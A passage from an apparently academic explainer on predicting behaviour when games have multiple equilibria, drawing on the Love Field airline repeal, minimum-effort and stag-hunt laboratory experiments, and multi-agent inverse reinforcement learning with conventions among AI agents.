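| Southwest | 0.474 | 0.508 | 0.451 | 0.471 |
| United | 0.147 | -0.009 | 0.043 | 0 |

No airline exceeded the maximum that Ciliberto and Tamer had predicted for it. Delta and Southwest came close, each adding about 37 or 38 of the 81 routes. American served slightly fewer routes than before, and United's share didn't change. Because the prediction for American had no matching minimum, it allowed anything from no new routes to almost half of them, a range that Canen and Song consider too wide for policy analysis.

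### What the maximum measures

An airline's total entry can rise by more than the reported maximum, because the airline may enter more routes as part of several combinations of airlines and the maximum covers only one. With six players, a route can have any of 64 combinations. For each, Ciliberto and Tamer computed the highest probability that any selection rule could give it, before and after repeal. They then reported the largest increase for any single combination that included the airline. They didn't add up the highest probabilities for all these combinations, because the combinations can't all reach them at once.

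The two-firm example shows how large the difference can be. When the government pays 0.5 to both firms, the highest probability that both enter rises from 1/9 to 1/4, while the highest probability that firm 1 enters alone falls slightly. Ciliberto and Tamer's measure for firm 1 would therefore be 1/4 - 1/9 = 0.139, but firm 1's total probability of entry can rise by as much as 0.222. Since an actual increase above 0.139 wouldn't refute the model, finding a smaller one supports it only weakly.

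The maxima also depend on how Ciliberto and Tamer modeled unobserved profits. The figures in the table come from a version that allows these profits to be correlated across airlines. In a version without correlation, the maximum was 0.377 for Delta and 0.270 for Southwest. In another version, which left out each airline's presence at the two airports, the maxima were 0.432 and 0.423. The actual increases were larger than all four.

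Some of that excess may be due to the different sets of routes. If repeal had no effect on the other 12 of the 93 simulated routes, the average increases over all 93 would be 0.40 for Delta and 0.41 for Southwest. These are still above the maxima in the version without correlation, but below those in the version without airport presence.

Ciliberto and Tamer also predicted that the probability of a route having no service would fall by 0.64. As in the two-firm example, this prediction doesn't depend on equilibrium selection. It would test the estimated payoffs better than the maxima do, but Canen and Song's comparison covers only entry by the four individual airlines.

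The model's fit to the original data was already a reason for caution. In the version used for the table, the observed combination of airlines on a route was among the predicted equilibria only 34 percent of the time. Bounds that allow every selection rule can still miss the outcome after a change if the model's equilibria often exclude the outcome observed before it.

### Forecasts from comparable routes

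For the linear forecast, Canen and Song regressed each airline's entry on the characteristics of the route and of all four airlines, including an indicator for whether the Wright Amendment restricted the route. They then set the indicator to zero on the restricted routes to predict entry after repeal, and subtracted actual entry before repeal to get the predicted change. The nonparametric forecast averages entry on unrestricted routes, giving more weight to those with characteristics similar to the restricted route's. It is closer to what their theorem requires, because equilibrium entry needn't be linear in these characteristics. But to make it workable, they had to leave out several variables, including population and a measure of costs.

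Both forecasts were accurate for Southwest. The linear one was 0.037 too high, or one standard error, and the nonparametric one was 0.020 too low. For Delta, the linear forecast was 0.483 too low and the nonparametric one 0.286 too low, or 11 and 7 standard errors. The linear forecast captured the negligible entry by American and United. Canen and Song say the nonparametric one did too, but it predicted that American would add about a tenth of the routes, when American actually lost a few.

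A simple benchmark, forecasting no change for any of the four airlines, has an average error of 0.243, compared with 0.135 for the linear forecast and 0.129 for the nonparametric one. All of this improvement comes from Southwest. For the other three airlines, Canen and Song's methods did no better than the benchmark, with an average error of about 0.17 under all three forecasts.

Southwest was also probably the easiest airline to predict. When Ciliberto and Tamer checked its website, it was already selling one-stop trips between Love Field and 43 cities outside the permitted area. Some of the increase that Canen and Song measured may therefore have occurred between 2006 and 2014, under the partial repeal.

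Canen and Song made their forecasts after the outcome was known. Their data come from before the repeal, and they report two methods, one of which performed badly for American. But they still had to choose which variables to drop and how to estimate the regression, and a researcher who knows the outcome may unintentionally favor choices that bring the forecast closer to it. A forecast published before 2014 would have been a stronger test.

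### Why the forecasts for Delta failed

A change in equilibrium selection could explain Delta's unexpected entry. Ciliberto and Tamer estimate that 92 percent of markets have several equilibria that differ in which airlines enter, so selection could in principle explain a prediction error of almost any size. By 2015, Southwest and Delta had entered many routes and American and United had not. Canen and Song consider this pattern broadly consistent with multiple equilibria, but it is also consistent with a single equilibrium in which Southwest and Delta had more to gain from entering.

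Several other changes could have produced the same error:

- **Connecting flights.** Delta flew from Love Field only to Atlanta, but its passengers could connect there to many other cities, and the data count each of those cities as a separate route. One decision to fly to Atlanta could therefore account for most or all of Delta's new routes.
- **A merger.** Delta completed its acquisition of Northwest in 2010. Northwest had been a separate airline in the original data, so by 2015 both the list of players and Delta's network had changed.
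- **Gates.** The agreement to repeal the law also reduced the number of gates at Love Field, to limit its competition with Dallas/Fort Worth. The comparison routes didn't have this restriction.
- **Airport presence.** An airline is more likely to enter a route if it already serves many others from the same airport. Canen and Song held this variable at its old value, but it rises once an airline can add routes from Love Field.

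Connecting flights also make the standard errors misleading. Canen and Song calculated them as if routes were independent, but if Delta made one decision that affected 37 routes, those routes are closer to a single observation than to 37. If Southwest also planned its network at Love Field as a whole, the successful prediction for Southwest is less impressive than it looks.

The gate limits and changes in airport presence mean that the repeal changed more than the one observed factor in the regression. The conditions of Canen and Song's theorem therefore didn't hold, whether or not equilibrium selection stayed the same. Re-estimating the regression on unrestricted routes in 2015 would help narrow down the explanation. If it then predicted Delta's entry at Love Field correctly, the cause would probably be a change in Delta's behavior everywhere, such as one due to the merger.

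Canen and Song also simulated 200,000 two-firm markets to study how much a change in selection alone would matter. They gave each firm half of the disputed markets before the policy, then changed that share. The error in firm 1's probability of entry stayed below 0.03 when the change in selection was mild and few markets had several equilibria. When firm 1 got all the disputed markets, the true outcome could fall outside their bounds, particularly for small policy changes, because these move few markets beyond the data and so produce narrow bounds. The simulations are only partly reassuring for airlines, since almost all airline markets seem to have several equilibria.

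### Testing selection with known payoffs

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change one part of the game at a time, so a failed prediction can't be due to mergers, missing data on gates or errors in estimated profits. Participants may care about more than the money they earn, but the experimenter can give the same payoffs to groups with different histories and compare how they play.

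Many of these experiments use the minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 and does better when the lowest number in the group is higher. For example, a team may be unable to finish a report until its slowest member is done. In the version used by Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a player earns, in dollars,

0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) - 0.10 × (own choice).

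If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $0.90, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.30. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a player who goes higher spends more without raising the minimum, and one who goes lower saves $0.10 but loses $0.20 for each step down. All players prefer the equilibrium at 7, but a player who chooses 7 loses $0.30 if anyone else chooses 1.

Weber collected results from several earlier experiments, including those that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990. The table gives the lowest choice in the fifth round.

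| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 2 to 6 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An analyst who watched pairs play and expected larger groups to select the same equilibrium would make a very large error. Group size doesn't change the payoff formula or which common choices are equilibria, but a player in a larger group has to trust more people. If the others choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. That requires being more than 50 percent sure of one partner in a pair, but about 94 percent sure of each of the other 11 players in a group of 12, if they choose independently.

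These results show that an analyst shouldn't apply the equilibrium selection found in two-firm markets to markets with many firms just because the payoffs have the same form. They don't contradict Canen and Song's theorem, which excludes changes in the set of players.

### Carrying a precedent into another game

In a related 1991 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. When a group played the same version of the game repeatedly, the first round's median persisted, so past choices predicted the next round very well. *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) reports little evidence that this precedent carried over when groups switched to a version with different payoffs, which made past choices a poor guide to behavior there.

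Later experiments found more transfer. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) used the stag hunt, in which two players each choose between a safe action and one that pays more only if both choose it. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the safe action, and also for both to choose the other, which is better for both. The standard view at the time was that people who play the same stag hunt repeatedly settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose action is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action. For example, if two shops would each earn 0.3 by entering together but lose 0.7 by entering alone, staying out is risk-dominant.

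Rankin and colleagues had cohorts of eight people play 75 similar stag hunts and changed the payoffs and the positions of the actions each time. Participants couldn't just repeat an earlier choice, so they had to find a principle that applied to all the games. Whenever a cohort settled on a convention, it was to play the equilibrium better for both players. Cooper and Van Huyck repeated the experiment and found the same. An analyst who had watched people play one fixed stag hunt might therefore have predicted the wrong convention for this series.

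The economists Van Huyck and Cooper bet $5 on whether people who had learned to choose the better equilibrium in stag hunts would also do so in a harder game, a minimum-effort game with eight players. Van Huyck thought they would, while Cooper expected their choices to fall to the lowest number. They tested this with two groups of eight. Both groups learned to choose the better equilibrium in the stag hunts, but their choices in the minimum-effort game quickly fell to the lowest number, so Cooper won the bet.

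Cooper and Van Huyck explain why this was too hard a test. In a stag hunt, a player needs only one other person to cooperate, but in the larger game all seven others must. If a player is 80 percent sure of each person and they choose independently, the probability that all seven cooperate is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. Even if most participants applied the principle they had learned, the few who didn't would ruin the result for everyone.

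They therefore designed a more forgiving test. Eight players again chose numbers from 1 to 7, but each did best by matching the kth lowest choice among the other seven. The experimenters drew k at random from 1 to 7 and announced it before each of 14 rounds. With k = 1, the game is almost the minimum-effort game, but a few low choices do less damage when k is higher. Players who had first played the 75 stag hunts chose higher numbers than players who hadn't. Cohorts that had settled on the better equilibrium in those hunts chose the highest numbers.

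Cooper and Van Huyck attribute the difference between cohorts mainly to what people learned, rather than to some cohorts containing more optimistic people, because participants' first choices in the stag hunts did little to predict how they later played the number games. A forecaster who observes only firms' initial behavior in an old market may likewise miss what they have learned since.

Experience can also be harmful. In another treatment, groups without stag hunt experience played with the same k throughout. After some practice, they chose higher numbers at every value of k than groups whose k changed randomly, and the difference was very large when k was high. Players facing a changing k gave nearly as much weight to experience with very different values of k as to experience with similar ones. So two groups facing the same payoffs and equilibria could play differently because of the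 other games they had been playing.

A retailer that competes in many kinds of town may form its expectations for all of them together. A policy that changes payoffs in most of those towns may then also affect behavior in the towns where payoffs stay the same, which is a problem for an analyst who uses the unchanged towns as comparison markets.

Transfer may also work in only one direction. Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2012) found strong transfer from median games to minimum-effort games, but none in the opposite order and little when people played both at the same time. In Devetag (2005), groups usually coordinated well in a critical-mass game, in which an action pays off once enough people choose it, and this experience raised their choices in a later minimum-effort game. Cooper and Van Huyck conclude that in most studies, efficient play carries over to games where it is harder to achieve.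 They note an exception, Duffy and Fehr (2015), in which the way people selected an equilibrium did not transfer.

### Raising and lowering incentives

A subsidy or tax usually changes the payoffs of people who have already been playing together. Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied this case in *A change would do you good*, where participants played employees of a firm in a minimum-effort game. At first the benefit of coordinating was low compared with the cost of effort, and most groups ended up in an inefficient equilibrium. Brandts and Cooper then raised the benefit, and coordination improved, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When they later lowered the benefit for groups that had reached higher effort, behavior changed little.

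Cooper and Van Huyck report that this result held even when participants returned to the original payoffs. The same people therefore behaved differently under the same payoffs before and after they experienced the higher incentives. An analyst who used behavior before the increase to predict behavior after its removal would have been too pessimistic.

In the payment app example, a temporary subsidy also had a lasting effect, but only because it was large enough to eliminate the low equilibrium. Raising incentives doesn't eliminate it in a minimum-effort game. If each step of the minimum in Weber's version were worth $0.30 instead of $0.20, every common choice would still be an equilibrium, and the confidence that a player in a group of 12 needs in each of the others would fall only from 94 to about 90 percent.

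The announcement of a change may therefore matter more than its size, because the announcement gives everyone a reason to expect the others to try again. This would fit Brandts and Cooper's finding that small increases worked as well as large ones, and Myerson's view that anything that draws attention to an equilibrium can bring it about. If so, an analyst can't use continuity to predict the effect of a small, well-publicized incentive on a group stuck in a bad equilibrium.

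### Adding newcomers

Weber tested whether a group that coordinates well while small can keep doing so as it grows. In each session, 12 students saw the payoff table together. Two played the minimum-effort game for several rounds, and others joined on a schedule that everyone knew, until all 12 were playing. The growing groups played 22 rounds. In some sessions, the newcomers saw the minimum from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had seen it. In others, they waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier play.

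For comparison, Weber had five groups play as groups of 12 from the start. None of them coordinated on a number above 1, and neither did the groups whose newcomers hadn't seen earlier play. Several of the groups with informed newcomers did, some of them on 7, so growth with a shared history made efficient play possible but didn't guarantee it.

Weber's learning model explains why information matters. A player who was in the group last round has the intended choice

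(1 - b) × (own last choice) + b × (last minimum in the group) + random error,

which the model then rounds to a whole number. The weight b is between 0 and 1. The error represents uncertainty about what others will do, and its variance shrinks as the group gains experience. Informed newcomers begin with their own first guess and adjust it toward the last minimum. Uninformed newcomers rely on the first guess alone, and their arrival makes everyone more uncertain. More uncertainty produces more very low choices, and one such choice is enough to lower the minimum.

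By the end, all of Weber's groups had 12 players and the same payoffs, so neither group size nor payoffs can explain why some coordinated and others didn't. An analyst who had seen only groups that started with 12 players would have predicted failure with great confidence. All 19 groups that started large had failed, counting the groups of at least eight in earlier experiments. If such groups succeeded 15 percent of the time, the chance of 19 failures in a row would be less than 5 percent. A low estimated success rate would be correct for new groups that started large but wrong for groups that had grown slowly.

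Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, studied a game in which participants could contribute to a common project that became more productive as the group grew. Slow growth led to more cooperation than fast growth and left both newcomers and existing members better off. This suggests that admitting many newcomers at once can disrupt a group even when all its members would benefit from its growth. The result isn't direct evidence on equilibrium selection, because players in such games can gain by contributing less whatever they expect from others.

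Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let people choose their groups in a minimum-effort game where larger groups could earn more. Groups could merge, and members could leave. Large groups that coordinated efficiently formed in most of the communities. Small groups first established a norm of high effort and of not panicking when the minimum occasionally fell, and people who had doubts at first eventually followed it. Assigning partners may therefore lead to a different equilibrium from letting people choose them, even if the final groups have the same size and payoffs.

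### From students to firms

The laboratory results support predicting that the same equilibrium will continue when people who already coordinate well stay together under somewhat worse incentives. They give less reason to expect a bad equilibrium to persist after incentives improve. When new players arrive, the analyst needs to know what the newcomers have seen and whether the existing players know they have seen it. Brandts and Cooper's results show that equilibrium selection can fail to carry over even when the payoffs and players are the same, so an analyst can't derive from the rules of the game that it will.

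It is harder to say how often invariance fails in markets. Weber's student participants earned at most $0.90 per round and could not talk to each other. Firms can announce their plans, although antitrust law limits what they may discuss. According to Weber, other experiments found that communication helps small groups coordinate, but large groups have difficulty even with it. Firms also have much more at stake and can hire people to study their rivals.

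Unlike firms, students in experiments know their payoffs exactly. In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's large groups, the lowest choice had reached 1 in every session after three rounds. In the British electricity market, where firms also had to learn how demand would respond, prices took years to settle. A laboratory experiment can therefore suggest which way a group will move, but not how many years a market will take to get there.

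These experiments differ from the Love Field case mainly in whether the players agree on the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt and the minimum-effort game, everyone prefers the same equilibrium but has to trust the others to choose it. When a route can support only one airline, the airlines disagree about which equilibrium is best. The experiments are therefore most relevant to choices like adopting a payment app or opening shops on the same street, and are of little use for predicting whether Delta or American would get a disputed route.

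Weber noted that large firms often coordinate well, although large groups in the laboratory almost never did, and concluded that their histories might explain the difference. An analyst who uses comparison markets should therefore match them on history as well as payoffs. For example, if one of two supermarket chains in a subsidized region is new, towns where a newcomer entered after the subsidy began are the best guide, especially if the newcomer could see how the incumbents had behaved.

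## Predicting play with new partners from inferred rewards

Artificial agents also learn to coordinate, and they may later meet partners that learned elsewhere. For example, delivery robots from two companies may start sharing corridors. To predict what the robots will do, an analyst can first use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards each one pursues from its observed behavior. The multi-agent version infers rewards under which several agents' behavior is an equilibrium, much as economists estimated airlines' profits from their entry decisions.

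Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov game. In each period the game is in some state, such as the positions of all the robots. The agents choose actions at the same time, each receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on their actions. Each agent maximizes its total reward, counting a reward t periods away γᵗ times as much as one today, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

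### Why infer rewards instead of copying behavior

Copying an agent is often simpler than inferring its rewards. Behavior cloning trains a program to choose the same action as the observed agent in each state. The usual argument against it is that an agent's behavior depends on the environment, while its rewards stay the same when the environment changes. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that closes a train line. A program that copied commuters would keep sending them to the closed line. An analyst who knows how much each commuter cares about speed, cost and crowding can work out which route each would take instead.

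This argument can fail even for a single agent, because different rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an inferred reward function wrongly adds 10 for being on a bridge and subtracts 9 for taking the only road to it. The 10 comes one period later, so it is worth 9 when the agent chooses the road, and the two errors cancel. If a second road to the bridge opens, a program trained on these rewards will take it to collect the 10, which was never part of the original agent's rewards.

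Watching an agent with the same goals in two environments can rule out such errors, but only if the environments differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the opposite of the true reward explains the agent's behavior in both environments almost perfectly. In both, the agent's actions have little or no effect on what happens next, so its behavior reveals little about its reward. A program trained on the opposite reward performs very poorly in a third environment, where actions do affect what happens next.

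With several agents, even the correct rewards may not be enough to predict behavior. Tran and colleagues plan for each commuter separately, but crowding on the remaining lines depends on where the other commuters go, so the new environment may have several equilibria.

### What one observed equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the first step, inferring the rewards, is also harder with several agents. They define the feasible reward set as all rewards under which the observed strategies π* are a Nash equilibrium. A reward function belongs to the set if, for every player i, every state and every alternative strategy πᵢ,

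Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*),

where Vᵢ is player i's expected total reward and π₋ᵢ* are the other players' observed strategies. This is the identified set for rewards when the analyst knows the strategies exactly.

The inequality compares a player's options only against what the others were observed to do. It doesn't determine which action would be best if the others acted differently, which an analyst needs to know when the partner changes.

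In an earlier version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a stag hunt in which the analyst sees both players hunt stag. The table shows one possible set of true rewards and two sets that explain the observation equally well.

| Player 1, player 2 | True rewards | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | -1, 2 |
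| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, -1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | -1, -1 | -10, -10 |
| Pure equilibria | Both stag; both hare | Both stag | Both stag; one stag and one hare (two ways) |

An analyst who inferred the first alternative would wrongly conclude that the players can't get stuck hunting hare. Under the second alternative, one player could hunt stag while the other hunts hare. In the true game, both would then earn nothing, and the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching.

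This gain of 3 is the Nash gap, the most any player could gain by deviating alone. For a set of strategies π̂ that agents learn from inferred rewards, Freihaut and Ramponi compute

max over i and πᵢ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) - Vᵢ(π̂)],

using the true rewards for V. They prove that a single observed equilibrium can lead to a Nash gap of order 1/(1 - γ), even if the analyst knows that equilibrium and the environment exactly. For any algorithm that picks a non-constant reward function from the feasible set, there is a game in which this can happen. In their construction, the players' first choices determine whether they reach a state that pays or one that doesn't, so one failure to coordinate costs them rewards in every later period. If γ is 0.99, losing 1 in every period adds up to 100.

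The feasible set shrinks if the analyst makes a stronger assumption about the agents. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the feasible set for agents whose joint strategy is optimal, meaning that no other joint strategy would earn more under the inferred reward. That assumption may be reasonable for robots that one company trained as a team. But if two players in a stag hunt were stuck hunting hare, the analyst would infer that they can't do better, and would wrongly predict that they'd gain nothing by both switching to stag.

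### Transfer tests in a small grid world

Freihaut and Ramponi also tested whether inferred rewards transfer better than copied behavior, using two agents that moved around a 3 × 3 grid toward different goals. They computed an equilibrium for a version in which every move succeeds, and used up to 8,000 samples either to clone the agents' behavior or to infer their rewards. To choose one reward function from the feasible set, they started from a random one and looked for a similar one under which the observed actions were better than the alternatives by a wide margin. They then compared the two methods' Nash gaps in the original grid and in two changed ones.

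| Probability that the affected moves succeed | Change to the grid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | With few samples, cloning can have the smaller gap |
| 0.5 | Moving up from certain squares often fails | Cloning still does reasonably well, but inferred rewards do better |
| 0.0 | An obstacle blocks the way | With cloning, agent 1 never reaches its goal and the gap is as large as possible |

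The paper plots the gaps on a scale from 0 to 100 but doesn't list their values. The advantage of inferred rewards grew with the number of samples and the size of the change.

These results support the usual argument for inferring rewards when the environment changes but the partners stay the same. A cloned agent keeps walking into the obstacle, while an agent that plans with the inferred reward can find a way around it. But the agents in the test didn't meet unfamiliar partners, and a Nash gap of zero doesn't mean a prediction is correct. If a group of robots always keeps left, a prediction that they will all keep right is wrong even though its Nash gap is zero.

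Behavior cloning can also fail when the environment stays the same. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove that it can leave players with substantial regret in some Markov games, roughly those in which a player who deviates can reach states that the demonstrations seldom cover. Their two new algorithms therefore ask the observed agents what they would do, rather than relying only on recorded behavior.

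### Assuming a unique equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi's main remedy is to assume that agents randomize. In an entropy-regularized game, each player receives a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by λ, and chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp(expected value of the action / λ).

Players choose better actions more often, but they choose every action sometimes. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. Because each player sometimes hunts hare, the analyst also learns how that possibility affects the other's choice. In one example, one player hunts stag 78 percent of the time and the other 89 percent. If the analyst knows how strongly each player responds to rewards, and that the game is symmetric, she can calculate from these two numbers that hunting stag is worth 3 more than hunting hare when the partner hunts stag, and about 1 less when the partner hunts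 hare. This rules out both alternatives in the table. Freihaut and Ramponi also ran 10,000 simulations of a simple game. Rewards inferred from such behavior produced no new pure equilibria and were closer to the true rewards.

They state that regularization makes the equilibrium unique, but this isn't true for every λ. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If one goes left with probability q, the other goes left with probability

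p = 1/(1 + exp(-(2q - 1)/λ)).

When λ is at least 0.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. When λ is 0.25, there are three equilibria, in which each player goes left 2.1, 50 or 97.9 percent of the time. The payment app in the earlier example had three equilibria for the same reason. A group that nearly always goes left can't be in the random equilibrium, so its behavior is evidence that λ is small and the game still has several equilibria.

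Strong conventions also make the rewards harder to infer. The number of samples required for Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the lowest probability with which the agents take any action. If that probability falls from 10 to 1 percent, the guarantee requires 10,000 times as many samples.

Even with unlimited data, an analyst who observes behavior in one equilibrium can generally infer at most an action's average reward against the partner's usual mix of actions. That average doesn't apply to a new partner with a different mix. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the analyst can recover the full rewards, up to a constant and under further conditions, if each reward is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the partner's. In a one-period game, however, the partner's action then never affects which action is best, so the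 agents have no need to coordinate.

In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) make the prediction unique in another way. They imagine that agents take turns revising their choices before acting. Each agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), given the others' current choices, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. As the revisions continue, the probabilities of the different combinations of actions settle to the same distribution from any starting point. Yu and colleagues use this distribution as their solution concept and infer the rewards for which it best explains the observed behavior. They report that the inferred rewards correlate highly with the true ones, and that the resulting agents imitate the demonstrations much better than those trained with earlier methods.

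The method thus builds in a selection rule. In the game with two sides and β = 5, it predicts that the agents go left together 49.7 percent of the time, go right together equally often, and choose different sides 0.7 percent of the time. A group that always goes left doesn't fit this prediction, so the method has to attribute the group's convention to its rewards. If the agents share one reward function, β is 1, and they go left together 1,000 times as often as right, the inferred reward for going left together must exceed the reward for going right together by ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

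An analyst who reuses these rewards will mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose a building manager wants every robot to keep right. According to the inferred rewards, the robots would lose 6.9 at every meeting, but they would actually lose nothing once they had all switched.

### Two groups with the same rewards

An analyst can mispredict play even after inferring the rewards exactly. Suppose the agents in group A always go left and those in group B always go right. Every agent earns 1 for choosing the same side as its partner and 0 otherwise, and the analyst knows this. An agent from A now meets an agent from B.

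In the game's three Nash equilibria, the agents both go left, both go right, or both choose at random and match half the time. Allowing correlated equilibria doesn't lower the minimum average reward of 0.5. An agent advised to go left will do so only if its partner is at least as likely to go left as right, and the same holds, with the directions swapped, for an agent advised to go right, so the agents must match at least half the time. The analyst therefore predicts an average reward between 0.5 and 1.

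At the first meeting, the agent from A goes left, the agent from B goes right, and both earn 0. Bounds that include every equilibrium can therefore exclude the actual outcome, even when the rewards are known perfectly. Each agent chooses its best response to what it expects the other to do, but at least one expectation must be wrong. Nash equilibrium assumes that expectations are correct, and these agents have had no experience that would make theirs correct.

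Rationalizability doesn't require this assumption, so it allows all four combinations of actions and gives a range from 0 to 1. This range includes the actual outcome, 0, but rules out none of the possibilities. To predict 0, the analyst needs a model of what each agent expects, and can build one based on the agents' past partners.

Such a model can also predict what happens next. Suppose both agents use fictitious play, counting the choices of all their past partners, and keep their habits when left and right are tied. The agent from A has met 10 partners before, all of whom went left, and the agent from B has met 20, all of whom went right. The two agents will choose differently in their first 11 meetings. The agent from A then switches, and both go right from then on. Their average reward stays below 0.5, the lowest equilibrium reward, through the 21st meeting. If both had met 10 partners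 before, they would switch at the same time and keep choosing differently.

### Evidence from unfamiliar partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) reports similar failures in agents trained on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. Agents trained with copies of themselves did well with each other but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people. Every pair was rewarded for delivering soup, so different goals can't explain the gap.

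Hu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* using a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for matching on any of nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the tenth. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine. Two agents from separately trained pairs will match only one time in nine on average, for an expected reward of 0.11. Other-play trains agents not to rely on differences between interchangeable options, such as the order of the levers. Both agents then choose the tenth lever, the only one with a different reward, and receive 0.9.

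Other-play can't help groups A and B in the same way, because neither side stands out. When two agents using it first meet, they can do no better than choose at random and earn 0.5 on average. Other-play also assumes that the partner reasons in the same way. But members of group B go right by convention, so an agent that meets one should go right too, however arbitrary the convention is.

More recently, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner in a very large number of environments. These agents cooperated better with unfamiliar people than agents trained with competing methods did. The result resembles the experiments in which people who played many different stag hunts learned a principle they could apply to new games.

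Language-model agents can start with expectations learned from text, but they still have to adapt to each other. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play games in which both players want to match but prefer different options. GPT-4 often failed to take turns, the simple solution. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's choice before choosing. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from how the model used its expectations. These models are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence of why agents fail to coordinate than of how often current agents fail.

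Language models can also form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents from a population and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The populations agreed on a name without central coordination. They could favor some names even when individual agents had no initial preference, so an analyst who tested one agent at a time could not have predicted the convention. A committed minority could also overturn an established convention. Two populations of such agents could therefore have identical payoffs but incompatible habits, as groups A and B do.

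### Modeling conventions separately from rewards

To predict what happens when groups meet, the analyst can let each agent bring its own convention. Let c₁ and c₂ be the conventions of the two agents. The predicted probability of outcome y is then

P(y) = Σ P(c₁, c₂) × q(y | c₁, c₂),

where q is the probability of y when agent 1 follows c₁ and agent 2 follows c₂. The general formula for predictions in games selects one equilibrium for all players. This formula also allows combinations that are not equilibria, such as one agent going left and the other going right. If 30 percent of the partners that an agent from A meets also come from A and the rest come from B, it earns 0.3 on average until someone adapts.

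Data from several groups help an analyst learn both rewards and conventions. Freihaut and Ramponi note that observing more than one equilibrium would make the feasible reward set more informative. Group A's behavior shows that going left is at least as good as going right when the partner goes left, and group B's shows the reverse when the partner goes right. If the groups have the same rewards, an analyst can pool their data to learn the rewards, but should keep the groups separate when estimating conventions. Pooling the data for conventions too would wrongly suggest that every agent goes left half the time, and that an agent from A and one from B match in half their meetings.

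Carroll and colleagues separate the two parts differently. They represent the partner with a model that copies observed behavior, and use rewards to choose a response. This suits a partner that won't change its behavior soon, such as a robot with fixed software. If the partner also learns, the analyst has to model how quickly it learns.

The methods that assume a unique equilibrium don't separate conventions from rewards. Adding randomness can make rewards easier to infer, but it doesn't let us predict that when agents from A and B meet, they will start by going to different sides. Other-play and training in many environments are ways to build agents that depend less on particular conventions, so they help little in predicting agents that someone else has already trained.

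A few trial meetings, if the analyst can arrange them, are likely to be more informative than further data on each group alone. In the game with two sides, a single meeting between A and B reveals the conflict. Without trial meetings or any record of the new partner's behavior, the analyst should report the full range from 0 to 1 for the first meeting and use the equilibrium range only for agents that have had time to adapt to each other.

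## Designing incentives and agents from inferred rewards

Companies and governments often infer rewards to choose a policy, not just to predict the effects of one. A wrong assumption about equilibrium selection does more harm when it guides that choice. Always assuming the best equilibrium makes the forecast for a typical policy too optimistic, and a designer who compares many policies this way will tend to choose one whose forecast is especially optimistic.

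For example, suppose each policy has two equally likely equilibria, with values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10. A policy's better equilibrium is worth 6.67 on average, but the policy itself is worth 5 on average, so a forecaster who assumes the better equilibrium overestimates the policy's value by 1.67. A designer who picks the best of 20 such policies by their better equilibria expects 9.76 on average but gets 7.32, which raises the overestimate to 2.44.

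### Optimistic and pessimistic design

Let E(d) be the set of equilibria under policy d, and let W(d, e) be the designer's value when agents play equilibrium e. An optimistic designer solves

maximize over d the maximum of W(d, e) over e in E(d).

A pessimistic designer applies the maximin criterion instead and chooses the policy whose worst equilibrium has the highest value.

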